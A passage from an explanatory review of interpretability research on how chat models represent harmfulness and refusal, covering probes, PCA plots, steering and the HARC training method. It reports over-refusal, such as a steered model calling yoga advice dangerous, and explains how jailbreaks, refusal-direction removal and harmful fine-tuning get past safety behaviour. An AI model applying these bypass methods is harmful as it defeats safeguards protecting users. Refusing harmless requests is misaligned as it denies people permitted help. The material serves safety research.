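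PCA can miss the separation. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) plotted the same kind of hidden state for several chat models and found a fairly clear separation in most of them. In Gemma 1.1 7B, a Google model with strong safety training, the separation was not visible in the first two components, so the researchers had to plot a third to investigate. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a tool for visualising jailbreaks, addresses this problem with a second kind of plot, whose horizontal axis is the direction that a harmfulness probe has learned. Differences along that direction are therefore visible even when they are small compared with the variation in other directions.

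The choice of questions is probably a bigger limitation than the choice of components. Zheng and colleagues removed doubtful questions and describe the rest as unambiguously harmful or harmless. If the two groups are already far apart, a prompt can't separate them much further. The recognition hypothesis is most plausible for requests that are hard for a model to classify, such as a harmful request disguised as fiction, and the plots contain no disguised requests.

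The argument from the refusal direction is also somewhat circular. Zheng and colleagues fitted the direction to all 800 points, including the 600 with a safety prompt, and the prompts had raised refusal rates. The fitted direction will therefore tend to align with whatever direction the prompts move the points in. A stricter test would fit the direction to inputs without a safety prompt, then measure whether adding the prompt moves other inputs along it.

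For Llama 2, the two regressions are hard to tell apart. The model refused every harmful question and refused harmless ones only about 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the prompt. The refusal targets are therefore almost the same as the harmfulness labels, and the refusal direction could just as well be a harmfulness direction. Mistral 7B v0.1 is more informative because, without a prompt, it complied with harmful questions about half the time.

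The three safety prompts move hidden states in similar directions, but they might do so even if their words about safety had no effect. All three tell the model that it is an assistant and ask it to be respectful and truthful, and the short prompt is the opening of the Llama 2 prompt. The eight groups don't include a neutral system prompt of about the same length, which would have been a useful comparison.

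The plots show only a correlation between movement along the fitted direction and refusals. They would look the same if a safety prompt moved hidden states along that direction but raised refusals by some other mechanism.

### Newer models and disguised requests

All the models in these plots are small ones from 2023. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) repeated much of the procedure on three models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They projected the last input token's final-layer hidden state onto two principal components and fitted a boundary with logistic regression. Plain harmful and harmless requests again fell on different sides of the boundary in all three models.

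Their requests were less carefully matched. The harmless ones came from AlpacaEval and the harmful ones from AdvBench and a similar benchmark, so the two groups differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. These other differences could affect the projections, since *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports PCA plots in which harmful texts cluster with harmless rewrites of the same texts.

Ding and colleagues also plotted 100 jailbreaks, made with four methods that disguise a harmful request, for example as a code-completion task. The disguise moved the requests towards the harmless side. Adding an instruction to judge whether the request was safe moved them back towards the harmful side.

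The models tested were much better at judging jailbreaks than at resisting them. When one method wrapped AdvBench requests in nested fiction, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all of them correctly but resisted only 34% when asked to respond. For another method, Qwen2.5 7B labelled 84% correctly and resisted 8%.

This looks like evidence for the recognition hypothesis, at least for disguised requests. But an instruction to judge the request changes the task. The last input token now comes before a verdict instead of an answer, and its hidden state might differ for that reason alone. To distinguish better recognition from a general shift, one would also need to know how far the same instruction moves harmless requests, but Ding and colleagues describe the movement of the jailbreaks.

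Their behavioural tests suggest that recognising harm does not automatically lead to refusal. Their full defence tells the model to judge the request and then refuse if it is harmful. When they removed the part about how to respond, 87% of Gemma's replies to two kinds of jailbreak contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with none under the full defence. Many of these replies were probably not harmful, though. GPT-4o rated them 2.05 on average on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, compared with 4.45 for replies without any defence.

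### Other token positions and layers

The last input token is usually a marker that the chat template adds after the user's request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's text with the one at the last marker, the position Zheng and colleagues had used. Both hidden states are computed from the whole request, so both can carry information about it.

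When Zhao and colleagues removed the markers, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B.

To find out what each position represents, they used the cases in which harmfulness and refusal come apart. At every layer they calculated the mean hidden state of harmful requests that the model refused, μ_H, and of harmless requests that it accepted, μ_A. They then scored other requests by which mean they resembled more:

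$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_A)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score puts the request closer to the refused harmful ones. A harmful request that the model accepted should therefore score above zero if the position mainly represents harmfulness, and below zero if it mainly represents refusal.

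At the last token of the user's text, requests grouped on average by whether they were harmful, even when the model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the markers, they grouped instead by whether the model refused them. This grouping by refusal appeared in early layers for Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers for Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues warn that zero may not be the right boundary between the groups, since they probably overlap.

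Zheng and colleagues examined the last input token, where the hidden state seems to reflect refusal more than harmfulness. They found that a safety prompt adds little separation there, but the prompt could still improve recognition of harm at the end of the user's text. Separation at the last input token may also show only that the model is about to refuse, not that it has recognised harm. However, impending refusal can't fully explain the separation in models such as OpenChat-3.5. Without a safety prompt, that model complied with harmful questions in almost half of its replies, yet its hidden states still largely separated harmful from harmless questions.

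Results at other layers don't all agree. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones separated cleanly along a refusal direction at layer 11, but harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with the requests it did not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found these wrongly refused requests closer to the refused harmful ones at the end of the markers. The first study measured a projection onto one direction, while Zhao and colleagues measured similarity over the whole hidden state, and false refusals may depend on directions other than the main one.

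Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which makes it even less clear which token position to examine. The model may decide whether to refuse during these steps, after the last input token. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) records the final layer's hidden states just before the reasoning and just before the answer, for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It fits a single PCA to all four groups so that the two positions can be compared. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines earlier tokens to see whether they contain evidence of jailbreaks that get past a probe on the last token.

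### System prompts that move requests the other way

Researchers have repeated the plots of harmful and harmless requests more often than they have repeated the measurement of how a system prompt changes the plotted hidden states. The closest recent work is a study of personas, *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026). Cao gave Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E2B fifteen system prompts, which assigned five adversarial roles (such as an "unfiltered AI"), five harmless roles (such as a helpful paediatrician) and five personality traits (such as brutal honesty).

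Cao used the last prompt token, but instead of the top layer he chose the layer where the means of harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart relative to the typical size of a hidden state. This was layer 17 in one model and layer 23 in the other two. He then measured how far each trait moved harmful requests along the line between the two means:

$$p_\tau = a^{\top}(\bar{h}_\tau - \bar{h}_0)$$

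Here a is the unit vector from the harmless mean to the harmful mean, and the other two terms are the mean hidden states of harmful requests with trait τ and with no trait. Most of the values were negative, so the traits usually moved harmful requests towards the harmless side.

The traits also changed the models' behaviour. Cao compared each model's decisions on the same requests with and without each trait. Adding a trait changed the decision in 9% to 18% of cases for harmful requests and 11% to 21% for harmless ones, depending on the model. Some traits made the models refuse more harmless requests.

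Cao argues that the movement can blur the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This doesn't follow from the measurements, which cover only harmful requests. If a trait moved harmless requests by the same amount in the same direction, the gap between the two groups would stay the same, as in the invented example. The axis could also represent either harmfulness or refusal, because these models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, and Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates at the last prompt token.

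In a further PCA, this time on the shifts themselves, four dimensions contained 77% to 79% of the variance. Fifteen shifts measured from their average can span at most 14 dimensions, so this is less remarkable than it would be for thousands of points. But if the variance were spread evenly over those 14, any four would contain only 29%, so the traits seem to act along a few common directions. Traits of the same kind also tended to produce similar shifts.

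A safety prompt can also move requests away from refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studied how Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing may itself do harm. Adding guidance from clinicians to the prompt lowered the hidden states' projection onto the refusal direction. The prompts that Zheng and colleagues found to move requests towards refusal listed content to avoid or told the model to be safe, so the direction of the shift presumably depends on what the prompt asks for.

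Even text that gives no instruction about safety can shift a model's hidden states along a refusal direction. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary conversation with two other conditions, one where the model only had a tool available and one where the user asked it to use the tool. The researchers estimated a refusal direction in each tool condition and checked that it also predicted refusals in the other. They then averaged the two directions and measured each model's position along the result, setting ordinary conversation to 0 and the request to use the tool to 1. Most of the shift from 0 to 1 was already present when the tool was only available.

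## Tests of whether the separation reflects harm or wording

Harmful and harmless requests usually separate in plots of hidden states, but differences in grammar or vocabulary could produce that separation even if the model does not represent harmfulness.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and then tested them on data unlike the training data.

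### Requests from unfamiliar sources

Like Zheng and colleagues, they used the last input token's hidden state at the last layer. Their main probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The harmful ones came from one of two other collections, ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. These are the percentages of requests that the probes for Llama 3.1 8B labelled correctly:

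| Harmful training set | Held-out requests from the training sources | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |

The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions labelled 92.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests as harmless. Using a larger model didn't help, as the same probe on Llama 3.1 70B classified only 0.5% of HarmBench correctly.

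A score this low could mean only that the probe's threshold is in the wrong place for the new data. The results on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, allow a rough check. The ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged 7.5% of HarmBench and 5.8% of Dolly as harmful, which gives a d′ of 0.13. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, d′ converts to a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold:

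$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is about 0.54 here and about 0.65 for the BeaverTailsEval probe, so moving the threshold would not have made either probe separate harmful from harmless requests well.

### Separating phrasing from content

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which had no access to a language model and labeled each text by how often its words and short word sequences appeared in the harmful and harmless training texts. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A probe on Llama's first layer, where the model has done hardly any processing, got 97.9%. Near-perfect accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything beyond words.

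Next, they trained a new probe on AdvBench and Alpaca and had GPT-4o rewrite the AdvBench sentences with harmless words while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Llama's probe correctly labelled only 20.6% of the rewritten sentences as harmless. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten sentences, and the probe labelled 96.0% of the paraphrases correctly.

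The results are easier to compare as the percentage of requests that the probe flagged as harmful:

| Content | AdvBench phrasing | Other phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.5 | not reported |
| Harmless | 79.4 | 4.0 |

Making the content harmless while keeping the phrasing lowered the rate by 20 points, and then changing the phrasing lowered it by a further 75. So the probe relied mostly on phrasing, although the 20-point drop suggests that it also used some of the words. The most direct test would be the missing combination, harmful requests paraphrased out of AdvBench's style, because a probe that relies on phrasing should miss them.

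Wang and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary by running probes on the harmless half of XSTest. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these requests as harmful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words such as "kill", though the requests also differ in form from Alpaca's instructions.

The rewriting may also have had side effects. The instructions to GPT-4o asked for harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, and gave the example of changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A language model might well treat "lauder clothes" as a misspelt or disguised harmful request.

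### Why a shortcut doesn't rule out a representation of harm

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn superficial patterns, but not that the models fail to understand harm. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether each request was malicious, it correctly classified 99.8% of AdvBench requests, 99.5% of HarmBench requests and all Alpaca and Dolly requests.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose phrasing puts a request at 3 or −3 on one axis of the hidden-state space, and harm puts it at 1 or −1 on another. All the harmful training requests are at (3, 1) and all the harmless ones at (−3, −1). The boundary with the widest margin is then

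$$3x_1 + x_2 = 0$$

The probe flags a harmless request written in the harmful set's phrasing, which sits at (3, −1) and scores 8. It also misses a harmful request in the other phrasing, at (−3, 1), because the score is −8. Yet the second axis perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If all the training requests had the same phrasing, the probe could learn only from that axis.

Each pair of Zheng and colleagues' questions shares a verb, the "How to" form and a similar length, so the experiments on AdvBench and Alpaca don't show that phrasing explains the separation in Zheng's plots. Differences in vocabulary could still explain it. For example, only one of the two questions with "dispose" mentions a crime.

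Llama's accuracy when asked directly to judge requests also doesn't show whether the separation reflects harm or wording, because that instruction changes the task, as it did in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

### Probes on matched requests

XSTest is a harder test because the same alarming words appear in its harmful and harmless requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) sorted the dataset's 450 requests into eight groups, each containing a type of harmless request and its harmful counterparts. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the training data did not include the wording shared within the test group.

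Across four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73, and the probes outperformed it in every group for every model. These were base models, which have not had chat training, so the probes are less likely to be detecting an impending refusal than they would be in chat models. It is still possible, because base models sometimes refuse too.

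The advantage shrank when Tsatsos tested the XSTest-trained probes on OR-Bench. Their AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B the margin was 0.03, which is within the uncertainty. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are labelled harmless, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Some of the OR-Bench labels may be wrong, since they come from other models, but the probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

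Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, report an even higher AUC for Qwen2.5-7B on English XSTest requests, 0.997, compared with 0.534 from length alone. They describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation but do not mention keeping related requests in the same fold. A probe tested on a harmless question about "killing" a process may have been trained on several similar questions, which probably raised the score.

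Their main result comes from training probes on English requests and testing them on the same requests in nine other languages. For Amharic, the AUC was 0.977 on the unmatched AdvBench and Alpaca data but 0.561, close to chance, on the matched XSTest data. An unmatched test can thus suggest that the representation of harm survives translation when a matched test finds almost no sign of it. Poor translation may explain part of the drop, but Telugu fell much further than Vietnamese although the two translations scored about the same for quality.

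The probe's best layer also differed between the two datasets. In English, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B worked best at layer 13 on the unmatched data and at layer 23 on XSTest. For Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, the best layers were 3 and 20. Early layers may be enough for a test that mostly requires recognising words, which is a reason to be careful with good results from them. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.9 from early layers, though it also reports AUCs above 0.9 on held-out evaluations.

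*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used closer pairs, in which both requests have the same topic and similar framing but ask for different actions. One request might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other for help deploying it. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand.

Probes fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca for five models had AUCs of at least 0.996 on a broad test, but 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. With thresholds carried over from the broad data, they flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its publisher had modified to weaken refusals flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. These probes seem to detect dangerous topics.

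When Schwarz instead trained probes on labels from the matched pairs, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested. This is direct evidence that a probe can miss a distinction that is present in the hidden states. Vocabulary could still contribute to the result, because the legitimate requests may favour verbs such as "analyse".

Schwarz's probes rarely flagged XSTest's harmless requests, whereas Wang and colleagues' flagged 40% to 80%. Different thresholds may explain much of the gap. Schwarz set the threshold just low enough to flag about 95% of a sample of harmful requests, while a support vector machine puts its boundary midway between the groups, where unfamiliar requests are more likely to fall on the harmful side. The false alarm rate therefore depends on the probe and threshold, so it is a poor guide to what the model represents.

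### A withdrawn probe result

Matched data don't prevent every mistake. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied requests disguised by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and placing the text in a template that describes it as encoded. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. The researchers asked whether the disguise had destroyed the model's representation of harm or left it intact but unused.

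Researchers fitted a harm direction to the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless plain-text requests on the same themes, then applied it to encoded versions of the same requests. In all four models tested, it separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones almost perfectly, as if the encoding had left the representation intact.

But the encoded requests were versions of the same 200 requests used to fit the direction. When a model can decode a request, the encoded version's hidden state lies near the plain version's. The probe could therefore label the encoded requests correctly by matching each one to its original, without any general information about harm.

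When Zhang and colleagues tested their probe on requests it had not been fitted to, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, and they withdrew the result, leaving their original question open. A permutation test, which compares a probe with others fitted to shuffled labels, had not revealed the error. Request length alone gave an AUC of 0.65, because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74.

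The same flaw may affect the rewritten sentences in *False Sense of Security*. On rewritten versions of MaliciousInstruct, which has 100 questions, Llama's probes scored 17% and 19%. A held-out fifth of the set would be 20 questions, which allows only scores in multiples of 5%, so the test seems to have included rewrites of training sentences. If so, a probe may have flagged some of the original sentences because they matched particular sentences it had learned as harmful, and paraphrasing would have removed that match too. The 75-point effect of phrasing could therefore be an overestimate.

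Comparisons with and without a safety prompt run the same risk, since they usually put the same questions through both conditions.

### Better transfer to new sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) estimates how much testing a probe on familiar sources inflates its score, using four models and 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With ordinary cross-validation, AUCs were 0.08 to 0.165 higher than when a whole dataset was left out of training. Another classifier identified which dataset a text came from with a score of 96.6%, so a probe could easily learn to recognize the source instead of the harm.

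Probe performance doesn't always collapse on datasets left out of training. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity trained probes on a mixture of datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of the mixture. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on HarmBench was 0.81, well above the 0.54 and 0.65 estimated from Wang and colleagues' figures for the same model, although the harmless comparison texts differ. Training on many datasets probably helps because no single style of phrasing then predicts the label.

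David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The AUC on HarmBench rose to 0.91. They also tried calling the classes only "A" and "B". Averaged over nine datasets, Llama's AUC rose by 3.8 points with the real labels and 3.6 with "A" and "B". An irrelevant sentence about the ocean produced no gain.

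So the instruction's vocabulary wasn't responsible. Asking for a classification seems to make the relevant differences between inputs easier for a linear probe to find, which fits the models' high accuracy when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. Gains were small for Qwen3.5 9B, whose scores were already high. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself, and their "malicious" class includes jailbreaks and prompt injections as well as plainly harmful requests.

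### What to check in a plot or a probe

A reader can first check whether the harmful and harmless requests match in grammatical form, length and topic, and whether the researchers kept all versions of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data. Matching also matters when training a safety prompt, since a prompt optimised on unmatched data can exploit differences in form, length or topic.

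The test should also include sources that were not used for training or for choosing the layer and threshold. Results on those sources should include both AUC and performance at a fixed threshold. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a probe on a small Qwen model that had an AUC of 0.975 but caught only 65.4% of harmful requests when its false-alarm rate was limited to 1%.

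A word-count classifier should be tested on the same split as the probes. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of whether models represent what a speaker intends, trained probes on seven pairs of phrasings and tested them on an eighth. A word-count classifier scored 0.48 on the unseen phrasings, about chance, so shared vocabulary could not explain the probes' much better results.

By these standards, Zheng and colleagues' plots do well on matching but less well on variety. One language model wrote all 200 questions to one template, and a classifier using only word counts might separate the harmful questions from the harmless ones well. Even a probe that passed every check would not show whether the model uses the information when it refuses. Zhao and colleagues addressed that by changing the hidden states, and found that pushing them along the harmfulness direction could have the opposite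 effect to pushing them along the refusal direction.

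## Experiments that change the hidden states

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a direction affects replies, researchers therefore change the hidden state along it while the model runs and check whether the reply to the same request changes. If pushing the hidden state along the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, something along it can cause refusal. If removing the direction stops refusals, the model normally depends on it to refuse. Careful studies also try a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can change a reply.

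### Directions and steering

These experiments usually define a direction as the difference between the mean hidden states of two groups of requests, at the same layer and token position:

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_2$$

Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden state of a new request:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The later layers then compute from h′ instead of h. A larger α shifts h further, and a negative α shifts it in the opposite direction.

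Suppose that in two dimensions harmful requests average (3, 2) and harmless ones (0, −2), so v is (3, 4). Suppose also that the later layers produce a refusal whenever the second coordinate is above zero. The model answers a harmless request at (1, −1). With α = 0.2 the request moves to (1.6, −0.2), and the model still answers it. With α = 0.5 it moves to (2.5, 1), and the model refuses.

The first coordinate has no effect in this example, so a push along (0, 4) would have worked just as well. That coordinate might represent phrasing, which often differs between harmful and harmless test sets. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction has a component that causes refusal, but it doesn't show what that component represents.

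### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful instructions, taken from AdvBench and similar sets, and for harmless ones from Alpaca. They did this at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the difference vector that worked best on separate validation data.

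Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with most of a separate set of 100 harmful instructions and barely changed their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof. They picked the most effective candidate, which shows that one such direction exists but leaves open whether there are others. They also concede that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The yoga reply fits that reading, since danger was the stated reason.

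A smaller experiment on jailbreaks tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix made the hidden states of harmful instructions much less similar to the refusal direction, while random suffixes of the same length had little effect.

### Many directions with similar effects

Later work found more directions that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with weights of zero or more:

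$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

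Yet steering along any of the eleven directions produced nearly the same trade-off. Stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing context.

Geometry may explain part of this. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.5, pushing the hidden state by 10 along the first also pushes it by 5 along the second. A strong enough push along any of the directions therefore moves the hidden state along whatever they share. Joad and colleagues found such a shared part using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, and others only in particular styles.

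Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Without the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. Steering along the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more often, with a strong effect in Llama models and a weaker one in Gemma. In a matched pair of prompts, the part specific to knowledge made the model talk more about what it didn't know, and the part specific to safety made it talk more about harm.

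A single direction in a model's hidden states is often enough to make it refuse, but that direction leaves out much of what the model represents about refusing. A safety prompt could therefore make the model refuse more often without moving its hidden states much along the direction a researcher has chosen.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction stands for refusal or for harm, so Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two. Hidden states group mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the user's text and mainly by refusal at the last template marker, so they took one direction from each position:

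$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{text}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{text}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}} = \mu^{\text{marker}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{marker}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

Zhao and colleagues then steered the hidden states for harmless instructions that the models normally answer. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 8B refuse up to 94% of them, at layer 9, and the refusal direction up to 100%, at layer 11. On Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. They speculate that models use harmfulness in deciding whether to refuse, but that harmfulness alone isn't always enough to make them refuse.

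Both directions can cause refusal, but they are quite different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2. For comparison, the hidden states of refused instructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted instructions had an average of −0.14.

#### A test where the two directions disagree

With an ordinary request, shifting the hidden states towards harmfulness or towards refusal leads to the same reply, a refusal. To distinguish the two effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A shift towards harmfulness should then produce "Certainly", while a shift towards refusal should produce "No".

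These are the main results on Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues steered harmless instructions forwards along each direction and harmful ones backwards.

| Instruction | Expected answer without steering | Steered along harmfulness | Steered along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Shifts to "Certainly" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Shifts to "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Changing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the instruction, while changing them along the refusal direction mostly did not. The other two models gave similar results, although the wording of the question had to vary because these small models sometimes answered the instruction instead.

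The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to the whole input, including the final markers, where it can act directly on the first word of the answer. They used the whole input because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 when they applied it to the instruction alone.

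That failure supports the main conclusion, since on roughly the same tokens one direction changed the verdict and the other didn't. It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. A direction that only made "No" and "I cannot" more likely would have given much the same results, and Zhao and colleagues describe the refusal direction as carrying surface-level refusal signals.

#### Harmfulness also varies by category

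Harmfulness also has more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each category of risk in another dataset, then applied these directions in reverse to requests about hate, harassment and violence. On Qwen2, the direction for that category made the model answer "No" to every request. The direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of the requests, and the average of all the categories' directions did so for 52%.

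Refusal directions were more alike across these categories than harmfulness directions. For hate, harassment and violence, the average cosine with the other categories was 0.89 for refusal and 0.6 for harmfulness. Joad and colleagues found much lower cosines between refusal directions, probably in part because they included refusals unrelated to harm.

#### What happens under jailbreaks and fine-tuning

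Zhao and colleagues also scored successful jailbreaks by how close their hidden states were to those of harmful requests and to those of refused requests. Adversarial suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score, but some of these prompts still scored as clearly harmful. Persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to comply with new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores of those instructions hardly changed.

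If a model still recognizes a request as harmful, a safety prompt could in principle help by strengthening the link between recognizing harm and refusing. Otherwise, the prompt would also have to help the model recognize the harm. However, all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues present their work as an existence proof that may not carry over to larger models.

### Training the two directions to move together

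If jailbreaks succeed because a model's harmfulness and refusal directions can activate separately, then training the model to activate both together should make it more resistant. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, first measuring the cosine similarity between the two directions at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12 and dropped in the late layers (20–28). In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

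At layer 27 of Llama, three kinds of successful jailbreak affected the internal representations of harmfulness and refusal differently. DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, left harmfulness high but suppressed refusal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a coding task, suppressed both. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed harmfulness but activated the refusal direction.

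The PAIR jailbreaks succeeded even though the hidden states had moved towards refusal. This is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines the reply. At least at that layer, a high value along that direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues also examined the first 32 tokens of the replies. Once Llama was writing a harmful reply to a DAN or PAIR prompt, its hidden states resembled those for other harmful replies, even when the request had not registered as harmful. This resemblance was weaker for CodeAttack.

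#### The training method

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains a small set of added weights. Let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the user's text and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the hidden state at the template marker and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

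where m is a chosen margin. The penalty reaches zero only when both values are at least m. For harmless prompts, any positive value of either one adds to the penalty. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The method updates the directions during training, because a direction computed from the original model gradually stops matching the changed one.

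#### Results on 7B to 72B models

Chua and colleagues tested the trained models on PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasive rewrites and a nested-fiction attack. They measured false refusals on XSTest and CoCoNot, another benchmark for when a model should and shouldn't comply. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, in percentages:

| Model | Training | Mean attack success rate | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, CoCoNot |
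|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning stopped many of the attacks but made both models refuse far more harmless requests. HARC stopped more of the attacks without a general rise in false refusals. This fits the idea that training tied refusal more closely to harm, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. HARC also used a term that keeps harmless replies close to the original model's, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked, and that term alone might account for much of the difference in false refusals.

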